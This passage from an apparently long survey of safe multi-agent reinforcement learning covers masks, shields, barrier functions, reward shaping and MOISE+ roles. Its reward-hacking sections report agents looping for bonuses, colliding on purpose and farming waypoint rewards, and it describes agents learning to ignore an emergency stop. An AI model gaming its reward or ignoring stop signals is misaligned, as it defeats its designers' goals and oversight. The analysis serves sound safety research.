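| Masks and validity predictor | 48.8 | 43.2 |

With its own predictions, the agent scored 43.2, almost as much as the agent trained without masks and 5.6 points less than it scored with true masks. Learning to predict validity therefore makes an agent usable without true masks and improves its play with them, but the predictions do not fully replace them. The weighting of mistakes in the predictor's training matters a great deal, since the agent scored only 21.2 when the predictor was trained with a standard loss that treats all actions alike.

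This is less reassuring for safety rules. The predictor was about 99 per cent accurate and its errors only lost points in a game, but an error about whether a crossing is free could cause a collision. Advocates of masks can answer that safety masks should stay on after training. That is a good answer if the rule can run on data from the robot's own sensors, but a poor one if the mask relied on information that only a simulator provides.

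### Building a shield from a rule

The masks in Craftax check simple preconditions, such as whether the player is standing on a ladder. Safety often requires looking further ahead. For example, if a heavy cart needs two cells to stop and is one cell from a wall at full speed, every action ends in a crash. To prevent this, the mask must block the cart from speeding up earlier, when doing so still looks harmless.

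A shield blocks such actions by working out in advance where they can lead. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct one for a team as follows:

1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, for instance "two agents never occupy the same cell". The resulting safety automaton leaves its accepting states as soon as the team breaks the rule.
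2. The designer supplies a rough model of the environment as a second automaton. It needs only the details that bear on the rule, such as the distance between the agents.
3. The software combines the two automata into a game. The environment picks the next observation, and the team answers with a joint action. The team loses if the game ever enters an unsafe state.
4. The software computes the winning region, which contains every state from which the team can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all safe states and repeatedly deletes those from which the environment can force the team out of the set.
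5. The finished shield lets a joint action through if it keeps the game inside the winning region. Otherwise the shield substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' choices as possible.

In the cart example, the fourth step deletes the state in which the cart is one cell from the wall at full speed, and then any state from which every action leads to it.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate the result with a blue agent directly to the left of an orange one in a row of six cells. Each can move left, move right or stay, so there are nine joint actions. Three of them cause a collision: blue stays while orange moves left, blue moves right while orange stays, or the two move towards each other. The shield blocks these and permits the other six. If orange tries to move into a stationary blue, the shield makes orange stay and subtracts 1 from its reward, so orange can learn not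 to try again.

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "post-posed shielding" for correcting an action after the agent has chosen it. In pre-posed shielding, the agent receives a list of permitted actions and chooses from it, as with a mask. Either way, the guarantee depends on the model, and the team may still break the rule if the real environment can do something that the rough model leaves out.

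### One shield for the team, or one for each area

A centralised shield checks the joint action of the whole team. The number of joint actions grows so quickly with team size that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a centralised shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. They therefore also tried factored shielding, which divides the map into blocks and gives each block its own shield to check the agents currently inside it. An agent can cross into another block only if both blocks' shields allow it. Otherwise it stays where it is.

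They tested both designs on four maps where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. The agents used CQ-learning, an algorithm in which each agent takes the other into account only where it has detected conflicts. These are the averages after training:

| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, centralised shield | Reward, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
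| ISR | 0.40 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

Agents had no collisions under either kind of shield. The centralised shield also raised the reward on three of the four maps, possibly because dangerous actions had made learning unstable. Teams with factored shields always earned less than teams with the centralised one, and only about half as much on the MIT map. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that agents lose time when they change shields, but the two shielded teams needed almost the same number of steps on the MIT map (28.4 and 30.0), so delay alone does not seem to explain the gap. Independent Q-learning, a simpler algorithm, earned 77.33 on that map with no shield and no collisions.

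That algorithm did much worse on the other maps. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the penalty for collisions, the agents still collided on some maps, and on two maps they learned to stop trying to reach their targets.

Factored shields also worked for teams of four, which were too large for a centralised shield. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded team had about 207 collisions in a task where the agents' paths crossed and about 14,419 in a second task, called antipodal. With factored shields there were none in either task. The shields reduced reward only slightly in the first task, but in the second, where agents got in each other's way more often, the unshielded team earned more.

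A centralised shield can assign roles to a limited extent. If the two-robot depot must never be left unguarded, the shield would change "both fetch" into "one fetches and one guards", which earns 10. It would allow "both guard" because that is safe, even though it earns nothing. Robots that choose by flipping fair coins would then average 7.5 instead of 5. If they were not penalised for corrections, both robots could learn to choose "fetch" every time and rely on the shield to switch one of them to guarding.

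A shared shield works only if a single device receives both robots' choices before either robot moves. Splitting the shield into one per agent removes that requirement but, as Adalat and colleagues point out, generally makes shielding more restrictive.

### Learning a shield from accidents

For cases where the designer has neither a model nor a precise rule, Melcer and colleagues let a team learn its shield from experience. Each agent has a network that rates the safety of its actions, and the agent may choose only those rated above one half. When a joint action proves unsafe, training lowers the rating of at least one of the individual actions in it. The ratings are scaled so that every agent always has at least one permitted action.

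Melcer and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen, and unsafe actions fell to zero in both. The shielded cooks earned nearly as much reward as unshielded ones, while cooks that received a large penalty for collisions never learned a useful policy. In the grid world, the agents first learned to collide on purpose, because a collision ended the episode and spared them the small penalty for each further step. The learned shield soon blocked these collisions, and the agents found their goals instead.

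The shield can learn only after the team has had accidents, so it lacks the main attraction of a mask, which is protection from the first step. The method also assumes that every agent sees the whole state and that a safe action always exists. The heavy cart breaks the second assumption. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses the first and reports settings in which agents with partial observations had no collisions and still did well at reaching their targets.

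### Masks for continuous actions

A steering angle or a motor's thrust can take any value in a range, so there is no list from which to delete actions. A mask has to exclude a region instead. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, compare three methods:

- **The ray mask** pulls every chosen action towards the centre of the permitted region until the whole range fits inside.
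- **The generator mask** describes the permitted region as a sum of line segments around a centre. The network chooses how far to go along each segment, so every choice lands inside the region.
- **The distributional mask** cuts off the probability outside the region and rescales the rest, much like the masked softmax.

Suppose thrust can range from −10 to 10, but only values from −2 to 6 are currently safe. The centre of the safe range is 2. The ray mask halves the distance from the centre for every value above 2, so 10 becomes 6, and 6 becomes 4. It therefore changes even actions that were already safe, whereas a discrete mask leaves permitted actions as they are.

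Stolz and colleagues tested the methods on single agents. The table gives the average returns for reaching a goal around an obstacle and for a simulated walking robot with a limit on total motor power.

| Method | Obstacle task | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | −71.0 | 1.2 |
| Random permitted action in place of a forbidden one | −60.2 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | 1,444 |
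| Distributional mask | −13.7 | too slow to test |

The walking results exaggerate the benefit of masking. An episode ended whenever the robot exceeded the power limit, and more than 92 per cent of its possible actions did so, which left an unmasked agent little chance to learn. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, an unmasked agent did slightly better than one with the ray mask, though it exceeded the old limit almost all the time.

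On the walking robot, the generator mask multiplied computing time by 1.6, the ray mask by 2.7 and the distributional mask by about 170. All three methods also need the permitted region to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or right but can't drive straight ahead, its safe actions form two separate regions, which together are not convex. The methods also require computing the permitted region in every state, which can be harder than the learning problem itself.

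### Barrier functions and teams in motion

Control barrier functions bring the idea of a shield to continuous motion. The designer defines a function b(s) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance between two robots minus the smallest distance allowed. The controller may then choose only actions that satisfy:

db/dt + α(b) ≥ 0

Here db/dt is the rate at which the safety margin changes under the chosen action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The function b is a control barrier function if every safe state has an action that meets this condition. A system that starts in a safe state and always takes such actions stays safe.

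If α(b) is 0.5b, two robots with a spare distance of 4 metres may approach each other at up to 2 metres per second. At 1 metre the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at 0 they may come no closer. The robots can use the space up to the boundary but must slow down as they near it. Extended versions of the condition cover vehicles whose controls set acceleration rather than speed. At each step, the controller usually solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that finds the best action within the limits.

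Ahmad and colleagues combine barrier functions with learning at two levels. A high-level policy chooses a manoeuvre for each vehicle, and a low-level controller carries it out while satisfying the barrier conditions. They tested the system in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and counted a vehicle as successful if it reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road. With 25 vehicles at a bottleneck, 99 per cent succeeded, compared with 75 per cent for the best of four other learning methods. At a tollgate with 40 vehicles, the figures were 99 and 11 per cent.

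Both levels were necessary. When Ahmad and colleagues kept the barrier functions but chose manoeuvres at random, success at the bottleneck fell to 65 per cent. No vehicle succeeded when they replaced the barrier functions with a conventional controller and kept the learned choice of manoeuvres.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, replace the quadratic programs with a direct formula. They rewrite each limit h(s) ≤ 0 as an equation, h(s) + μ = 0, where μ ≥ 0 is the unused margin. The formula then restricts each agent to movements that keep the equation true. Their system finished training in 8 to 10 hours, while a version with barrier functions and quadratic programs took more than five days.

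The formula guarantees safety in continuous time, but a computer acts in discrete steps. Each agent also tracks only its nearest neighbours and sees only part of its surroundings. Guo and colleagues therefore still observed violations, at a rate below 2 per cent. They say the method suits navigation better than tasks in which robots must touch or carry things.

To measure what each part contributes, they started with a simple controller that heads for the goals, added the safety formula, and then added a learned policy that sets waypoints for the agents. In the Spread task, the agents must divide a set of goals among themselves, while in the Target task each agent has its own goal. The table gives percentages of agents, and "successful" means both safe and at a goal.

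| System | Spread: safe | Spread: successful | Target: safe | Target: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple controller | 32.2 | 32.2 | 62.4 | 59.9 |
| With safety formula | 97.6 | 49.2 | 98.8 | 71.0 |
| With learned waypoints as well | 99.8 | 87.3 | 99.7 | 71.9 |

The safety formula prevented nearly all accidents in Spread, but half of the agents did not reach a goal, often because they got stuck or took poor routes. Learned waypoints raised success by 38 percentage points in Spread but only 1 point in Target. This difference is consistent with a safety layer that keeps agents apart but does not divide the goals among them. However, the learned policy both divides the goals and finds better routes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

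## Changing the reward: guidance that keeps the game and guidance that alters it

A safety layer can keep robots apart and still leave half of them short of their goals, because blocking harmful moves doesn't encourage useful ones. Reward shaping can encourage useful moves as well as discourage harmful ones. The designer adds terms to the reward for both, and the agents remain free to choose their actions.

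*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of several agents that must leave through the same exit. Restricting single actions might prevent collisions, but it would not encourage the agents to coordinate, so they could deadlock. Shaping also requires less work from the designer than a shield, because it needs no model of the environment, only a signal that the training software can compute, such as a count of finished jobs. With shaping, agents can depart from a minor preference when the situation calls for it. They don't need the extra reward after training, so it can use information available only in a simulator.

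Agents may pursue the extra reward instead of the task. In a 1998 case, Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist was supposed to ride to a goal but rode in a loop, repeatedly collecting a guidance bonus. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to the mathematical form of the bonus and identified a form that avoids them.

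### Bonuses that cancel out

Potential-based shaping starts with a potential, a function Φ(s) that gives every state a number. The designer gives promising states higher numbers. Whenever the environment moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives this extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor that the agent uses in learning. Entering a promising state usually earns a bonus, and leaving it for a worse one incurs a cost. Over a whole run, the discounted total is:

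Σ γᵗF(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to −Φ(s₀). If the run ends, this requires the final state to have a potential of 0. If the run never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero. The agent cannot change the state it starts in, so its total shaping reward is the same whatever it does.

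Suppose a robot carries a parcel from a shelf through a corridor to a dock, where the run ends. The potentials are 2 for the shelf, 5 for the corridor and 0 for the dock, and γ is 0.9. The table compares shaping based on these potentials with a plain bonus of 3 for entering the corridor.

| Route | Total from the potential | Total from the plain bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf, corridor, dock | 2.5 − 4.5 = −2 | 3 |
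| Shelf, corridor, shelf, corridor, dock | 2.5 − 2.88 + 2.025 − 3.645 = −2 | 3 + 2.43 = 5.43 |

The detour adds no reward under the potential but does under the plain bonus. If a delivery earns 10, the discounted return with the plain bonus is 12 for going straight to the dock and 15.79 for moving back and forth between shelf and corridor forever, so the best policy is never to deliver the parcel.

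### The same equilibria, but not always the same outcome

For a team, the important question is whether shaping changes the equilibria. If the other agents' policies are fixed, potential-based shaping changes agent i's return by the same amount, −Φᵢ(s₀), whichever policy it adopts, so any policy that was best against those teammates is still best. This holds for every agent, and Devlin and Kudenko (2011) used it in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* to prove that the equilibria stay the same however many agents receive shaping.

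*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves that a Markov game keeps the same Nash equilibria if each agent's shaping has the form γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s), however the agents' rewards differ. If any agent's shaping lacks this form, there are transitions and rewards for which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original.

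The proof of the second half constructs such a game. Suppose an agent can go from s₁ to s₃ directly or through s₂, and the total shaping reward is Δ larger for the detour. Lu and colleagues give the direct route a true reward of Δ/2 and let the other agents' actions have no effect. The direct route is then better by Δ/2 without shaping, but the detour is better by Δ/2 once shaping is added. With potential-based shaping, Δ is always zero because the total shaping reward depends only on where the route starts and ends. Other kinds of bonus are therefore risky when the designer does not know the game in detail, though they need not do harm in every game. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021) extends both halves to very large populations, in which each agent responds to the overall distribution of the others.

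The equilibria stay the same, but the agents may learn a different one. Devlin and Kudenko show that shaping has the same effect as raising an agent's initial estimates of its action values by Φ(s). For a lone agent using standard Q-learning, a poor starting estimate only delays learning the optimal policy. In a team, one agent's early choices change what the others experience, which can lead them all to a different equilibrium. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) finds that even for a single agent, the benefit of a potential depends on the initial values and on the rewards from the environment.

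Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the effect in a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe option, which earns 9, and a risky one. After the risky choice, each agent picks action a or b, and the reward is 10 if they match and −10 if they do not. The safe option and the two ways of matching are equilibria, but a mismatch is not, because the first agent could have chosen the safe option. They ran each version of the experiment 100 times, with 100,000 episodes per run.

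| Extra reward | Result after training |
|---|---|
| None | Agents match 72 per cent of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | Agents match 100 per cent of the time |
| Potential that favours a mismatch | Agents take the safe option |
| Plain bonuses, including 30 for a mismatch | Agents mismatch |

With the misleading potential, the agents got one point less than in the best outcome. The misleading bonus was much worse because it made a true reward of −10 look like 20. Bad advice given through a potential can therefore, at worst, lead agents to a poor equilibrium that the game already had. This protects them less in games with very poor equilibria, such as the one in the depot where the robots flip coins and earn half of what they could.

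### A potential and a bonus in the depot

The two robots in the depot choose their jobs simultaneously in the same state, and then the run ends. All four combinations of jobs therefore receive the same shaping, −Φ(s₀). If Φ(s₀) is 4, the rewards of 0 and 10 become −4 and 6. The two divisions of labour still tie, and robots that flip fair coins still have no reason to change. Giving each robot its own potential would not help, because this would still only add a constant to each robot's rewards.

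The designer could instead pay robot A a bonus b for fetching. These are A's rewards:

| | A guards | A fetches | A fetches, b = 2 | A fetches, b = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B fetches** | 10 | b | 2 | 12 |
| **B guards** | 0 | 10 + b | 12 | 22 |

Even a small bonus breaks the tie. If B flips a fair coin, A earns 5 on average by guarding and 5 + b by fetching, so A learns to fetch more often. B then does better by guarding. However, while b is below 10, the opposite division, with A guarding and B fetching, is still an equilibrium, so if the robots have already settled into it, neither gains by switching alone.

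Once b exceeds 10, fetching is A's best choice whatever B does. The only equilibrium is for A to fetch and B to guard, so the designer has in effect assigned the jobs. This works as long as B adapts. If a fault makes B fetch every time, A will still fetch, because the bonus is worth more to it than guarding. The team then earns nothing and leaves the depot unguarded.

Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, change the game deliberately. They study agents with goals of their own, such as taxi drivers who cluster in the same districts, and argue that potential-based shaping does not guarantee a better equilibrium. In their method, the designer proposes incentives, such as road tolls, and simulated agents learn to respond. An optimiser then uses the results to improve the incentives. They prove that the search converges on the best incentives in games where a single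 function captures every agent's gain from changing its policy. They apply the method to a logistics problem with 2,000 agents and to traffic in part of London. The designer must be able to simulate the agents and know roughly what they want, so the method lacks one of shaping's main attractions.

### Writing a plan into a potential

A potential can guide an agent more when a job takes many steps. The total shaping reward is still fixed, but the agent receives it over several steps, and the early rewards can influence what it tries next.

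Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested this with two agents that had to collect six flags from several rooms and then reach a goal. Each agent saw only its own position and the flags it had picked up. At the end, both received 100 points for every flag the team had collected. The potential rose as an agent advanced through its plan, which was either joint or individual. The joint plan assigned two flags to one agent and four to the other. Each individual plan had the agent collect all six, as if it were alone.

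Agents with the joint plan consistently learned to collect all the flags. With individual plans, one agent typically abandoned its plan and went straight to the goal while the other collected all the flags, which took the team longer. Both pairs did better than agents without shaping. When Devlin and Kudenko added six more flags and a third agent, which started in the middle, agents with individual plans usually divided the flags sensibly, because it was clearer which agent was closest to each flag.

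These results qualify the conclusion drawn from the depot. A potential can steer a team towards a division of labour if the work passes through states that reflect that division. In the joint plan, though, a planner had already decided who would collect what. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, an earlier paper by Devlin and Kudenko, supplies the theory for potentials that, like these, change over time. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tests similar guidance in simulated football, including a scheme that encourages players to take specific roles.

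The ideal potential would be the agent's value function at equilibrium, meaning the total reward it can expect from each state onwards. Lu and colleagues show that an agent could then judge each action by its immediate reward alone. Calculating this function exactly requires a model of the environment, so in practice designers approximate it with distances, plans or their own judgement.

*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model instead. The model compares an image of a simulated football match with an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics", and their similarity serves as the potential. A larger model chooses from a pool of such potentials during training. Ma and colleagues report a higher win rate and play that looks more sensible to people.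 If the vision-language model misjudges a position, it may guide the team to a worse equilibrium, but it can't create a new one because the shaping is potential-based.

### Credit for a shared result

Shared rewards create a further problem for teams. If nine of ten robots deliver a parcel each and the tenth stands still, a shared reward of one point per parcel gives all ten robots 9 points. Training then reinforces the idle robot's behaviour along with everyone else's. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

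Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward (2002) gives each agent its own signal. It subtracts what the team would have earned if that agent had taken a default action:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

G is the team's reward, a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, and cᵢ is agent i's default action. If the default is to stand still, each robot that delivered a parcel receives 9 − 8 = 1, and the idle robot receives 9 − 9 = 0. The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action, so if its teammates' actions are held fixed, any change in action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. This gives each agent a clearer signal without rewarding it for lowering the team's reward.

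However, it does not break ties. Suppose the default in the depot is guarding. If B fetches, A's difference reward is 0 for guarding and −10 for fetching. If B guards, it is 0 for guarding and 10 for fetching. If B chooses by a fair coin flip, both jobs average 0 for A, so A still has no reason to prefer either.

The designer must also work out the reward for an action the agent did not take, which usually requires a simulator or a learned estimate. The counterfactual baseline, a related technique, serves the same purpose in policy gradient methods. Garrido-Merchán matches this baseline to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves transfer, a payment rule from auction theory under which bidders pay for the loss their presence causes others.

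### Turning a factory's rules into rewards

Ritz and colleagues tested how far shaping can express a whole specification. Their simulated factory has a 5 × 5 grid of machines and up to eight agents. Each agent carries an item that needs processing at several machines, and most cells have room for only one agent. The designer keeps a running score, and the agents receive the change in that score as their reward. In the full version, the score has six terms:

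| Event | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Finishing a task | +1.0 |
| Each time step | −0.1 |
| Operating a machine | −0.2 |
| Leaving the permitted paths | −0.1 |
| Colliding with another agent | −0.4 |
| Ignoring an emergency stop | −1.0 |

This resembles potential-based shaping, but there is no separate task reward. Without discounting, the changes sum to the agent's final score minus its initial score. The penalties are therefore part of the objective, and the theorem about equilibria does not guarantee that badly chosen weights are harmless. Most of the experiments also used different discount factors for the shaping and the learning algorithm, which violates another condition of the theorem.

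Ritz and colleagues trained ten sets of networks for each scheme, over 5,000 episodes of at most 50 steps. A reward only for completed items, with a small deduction per step, was too sparse for the agents to learn from. With a reward for each task, the agents learned but still broke many rules. With four agents, adding the penalties reduced violations without slowing the work. With eight, violations also fell, but the team took longer to finish under all three learning algorithms tested.

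In another version, the agents first learned with only the task reward, the step cost and the path penalty, and the designer added the other penalties after 2,000 and 3,000 episodes. Violations fell almost as far as when all the penalties applied from the beginning. Agents that learned independently finished nearly as fast as agents trained with no penalties for violations. QMIX benefited less, and the changes in reward disrupted learning in VDN, an algorithm that adds up the agents' individual values.

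The emergency stop created a conflict, because agents could finish sooner by ignoring it. When all penalties applied from the start, a team of six learned to obey the signal but failed to complete its work within 50 steps. When the penalties were phased in gradually, the team kept violations low and still performed adequately. The designer had to choose the size of such a penalty and when it would take effect, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would adjust the penalty automatically.

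Ritz and colleagues conclude that action restrictions alone cannot solve crowded scenarios like these, since deadlocks may remain. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training masked agents for comparison.

### Learning the extra reward automatically

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, remove the need to design the extra reward by hand. Their method is for tasks in which the original reward arrives rarely. A neural network learns to give a reward at every step, and this replaces the original reward in training. The method alternates between two phases:

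1. The agents train with the current learned reward, and the software stores short segments of their behaviour.
2. The software draws pairs of segments and checks which one earned an agent more of the original reward. It then adjusts the network so that the better segment receives the higher total.

The network's totals, R(k) and R(j), determine the probability it assigns to segment k being the better one:

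P(k better than j) = exp(R(k)) / [exp(R(k)) + exp(R(j))]

If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. Training corrects the network slightly if k really was better, and more strongly if it was not.

Abboud and Gal prove that the equilibria stay the same if the learned reward ranks every possible course of events exactly as the original does, for each agent and against any fixed policies of the others. Their theorem assumes a deterministic environment. It would not hold if outcomes were random, because a ranking does not include how much better one outcome is than another. If a safe option gives a reward of 4 and a gamble gives 0 or 10 with equal odds, the gamble is better on average. Changing the 4 to a 9 keeps the ranking but makes the safe option better. The network only approximates the right ranking, so the theorem motivates the design but does not guarantee its results.

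The experiments used a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles, on which 8, 16 or 32 agents repeatedly travelled to new goals. Each agent received 0.01 for every waypoint it entered on a precomputed path. To make the reward sparse, the environment delivered it only every 20 steps. The table gives the average total reward in training with IPPO, a version of MAPPO without a centralised critic. The potential in the middle column is based on the distance to the goal.

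| Agents | No shaping | Distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

With 16 agents, the advantage persisted when Abboud and Gal changed the delay to 10 or 30 steps. It disappeared when the original reward arrived immediately, as expected, because the learned reward then had no delay to make up for.

### When agents game the reward

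The agents that earned the high totals in the table hardly ever reached their goals. They had learned to move back and forth, collecting the small waypoint reward on every other step, much as the robot in the corridor would under a plain bonus.

Abboud and Gal blame a feedback loop. Early in training, the agents often blocked one another and tried few alternatives. The reward network was therefore trained mostly on segments of this kind, with few examples of anything better. The agents adapted to the reward it produced, and their behaviour became even more uniform. All of them shared one policy, which probably made the problem worse.

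Abboud and Gal then raised the exploration coefficient, which controls how strongly training favours random actions, from 0.023 to 0.35. Converted to goals reached by the whole team in a 256-step episode, their results for IPPO are:

| Agents | Low exploration | High exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 30.2 |

More exploration helped a great deal, although the agents still reached at most about one goal each. With MAPPO, a team of eight reached only about one goal per episode in total, even at the higher setting. Abboud and Gal report the number of goals reached only for ARMS, so it is unclear whether its agents reached more than the others. On 50 new maps, ARMS teams of 32 had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 7.8 without shaping and 6.6 with the distance potential. This suggests better coordination, but agents that make less progress towards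 their goals may also collide less.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In one, the reward is flawed, and agents score well through behaviour that the scoring rules allow but the designer did not intend. In the other, agents exploit bugs or gaps in the environment. Fixing the first kind generally means changing the reward, while fixing the second means repairing the environment.

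Extra exploration made the flaw in the waypoint reward less damaging but did not remove it. Rewarding each waypoint only once would be a more direct remedy. Adding potential-based shaping would not be enough, because it preserves the best policies of the original reward, even those that exploit a loophole. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, warns that each extra shaping term also gives the policy something new to exploit. Designers therefore have good reason to use few terms and to measure results such as completed deliveries separately from the reward.

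## Writing down roles and missions: the organisational view

Devlin and Kudenko's agents did best at collecting flags when a planner had already decided which flags each agent would fetch. Advocates of the organisational view regard this as normal, because someone has to decide how a team divides its work. They want the designer to write the division down in a form that people can read and software can enforce.

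The case for the organisational view begins with the fact that safety constraints don't specify who does which job, what goals the jobs serve or which duties no agent may neglect. In the test environment of *Coordination Matters* (2026), agents choose a task, travel to it and carry it out, while masks remove every invalid action, such as choosing a task that is finished or already taken. The main remaining difficulty is coordinating the agents' choices, because a mask computed from the current state can't stop two agents from choosing the same free task at the same moment.

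In the depot, one written line, "A fetches and B guards", assigns each agent a job, which neither a cost budget nor a potential could do. Soulé and colleagues also expect roles to narrow the range of policies that training has to search, and to let an operator compare what a trained agent does with what its role prescribes.

### A football team in MOISE+

Soulé and colleagues build on the language MOISE+, which Hübner and colleagues first presented with a football team as the example. A MOISE+ specification has three parts.

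The structural part defines roles, groups and the relations between roles. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2005), in *S-Moise+*, give the football team these positions:

| Group | Role | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Goalkeeper | 1 |
| Defence | Back | 3 |
| Attack | Midfielder | 5 |
| Attack | Attacker | 2 |
| Whole team | Leader | 1 |
| Whole team | Coach | 1 or 2 |

Some roles are compatible, meaning one agent may hold both. The leader, for example, is also one of the other players and can be a midfielder, but a back cannot also be the goalkeeper. Authority links put the goalkeeper in charge of the backs and the coach in charge of all the players. Other links determine which agents may exchange messages and which may know about each other.

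The functional part breaks a team goal down into smaller goals. A plan can have agents pursue these in sequence or in parallel, or choose one of them. In the rehearsed attack that Hübner and colleagues describe, the team wins the ball, three players take up positions, one passes to another on the wing, and the move ends with a shot. The specification groups the goals into three missions. The first covers winning the ball and passing it, the second running down the wing and crossing, and the third waiting in front of goal and shooting.

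The deontic part connects roles to missions through permissions and obligations. A back may take on the first mission, a midfielder must take on the second, and an attacker must take on the third. Because only this part connects the other two, a designer can reorganise the groups without rewriting the plans, and vice versa.

*Moise tutorial* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2010) shows how detailed such a specification can be. A goal may require a minimum number of agents, such as three players in position before a pass, and an obligation can have a deadline. The tutorial also distinguishes goals that an agent completes, such as delivering a parcel, from goals that it maintains for as long as the plan runs, such as keeping a depot guarded.

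### How the software holds agents to the specification

S-Moise+ enforces these rules while the agents run. A central program, the OrgManager, records which agents hold each role and which have committed to each mission. When an agent requests a role, the OrgManager checks that the role belongs to the group, has a vacancy and is compatible with the roles the agent already holds. When an agent requests to join a mission, the OrgManager checks that the agent's role permits or requires it.

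The OrgManager also controls the order in which goals become available. Suppose a midfielder commits to the second mission just after a teammate wins the ball. The OrgManager lists "take up a position in midfield" as a goal to pursue now, and makes "run to the opponents' back line" available only after the pass. The agents' programmers therefore do not have to write messages to synchronise the move.

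The OrgManager stops agents from taking on missions outside their roles. It can also list the missions that an agent has a duty to take on, but it does not guarantee that the agent will take them on. It does not enforce authority links either. Hübner and colleagues think that this would probably require changing how the agents reason.

The depot is easy to specify in this language as two incompatible roles, fetcher and guard, each filled by exactly one robot. If both robots ask to be the fetcher, the OrgManager accepts the request that arrives first and refuses the other. As with a shared shield, this works because both robots first send their choices to one device. The refused robot must still decide to apply for the other role, and MOISE+ does not cover why an agent adopts a role.

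### From written roles to trained agents

Engineers programmed the agents of these earlier systems by hand. Soulé and colleagues' framework, MOISE+MARL, applies the same vocabulary to agents that learn in a Dec-POMDP. It turns roles and goals into three kinds of rule, which they call constraint guides:

1. **The role action guide** takes an agent's history and its latest observation and returns the actions that its role expects. Each comes with a hardness, ch, between 0 and 1. At the default of 1, the agent must choose one of the expected actions.
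2. **The role reward guide** subtracts a penalty when the agent chooses an action outside that set.
3. **The goal reward guide** adds a bonus when the agent's history contains a sequence of events that marks a goal as reached.

The designer then assigns a role to each agent and links roles to missions through permissions and obligations. A wrapper around the environment applies the resulting masks and reward changes at every step of training, so standard algorithms such as MAPPO can run unmodified.

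Listing every history a rule applies to would be impractical, so designers can describe the histories with patterns. One pattern in the paper matches any history in which the agent saw o₁ and did a₁ at least once, and then saw o₂ and did a₂ up to twice. The project's code repository, *MOISE+MARL*, includes the rule "if the agent has just seen o₁ and done a₁, and now sees o₂, it may do a₁ or a₂". A designer can also write the rule as a Python function.

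With all the guides in place, an agent's reward at each step is:

r = R + Σₘ vₘ(t) Gₘ(h) / (1 − pₘ + ε) + ch × P(a)

R is the reward from the environment. The sum covers the missions m attached to the agent's role. vₘ(t) is 1 within the mission's time window and 0 outside it. Gₘ(h) is the weighted total of the bonuses for the mission's goals that appear in the agent's history h. pₘ is 1 for an obligation and 0 for a permission, and ε is a small positive constant. P(a) is negative if the action a falls outside the role and 0 otherwise.

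### One role in the kitchen

In Overcooked, Soulé and colleagues gave the agents three roles. The chef cooks and assembles dishes, the assistant chops and supplies ingredients, and the server takes finished dishes to the customers. The researchers describe the rules only informally, so the details and numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose the server is standing at the chopping board with empty hands. It can step in four directions, wait, or use the board. Chopping is not part of its role, so the role action guide returns the other five actions. Without a role, the server's policy would use the board with probability 0.5 and choose each of the other actions with probability 0.1. The effect of the role depends on its hardness:

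| Hardness | Probability of using the board | Probability of each other action |
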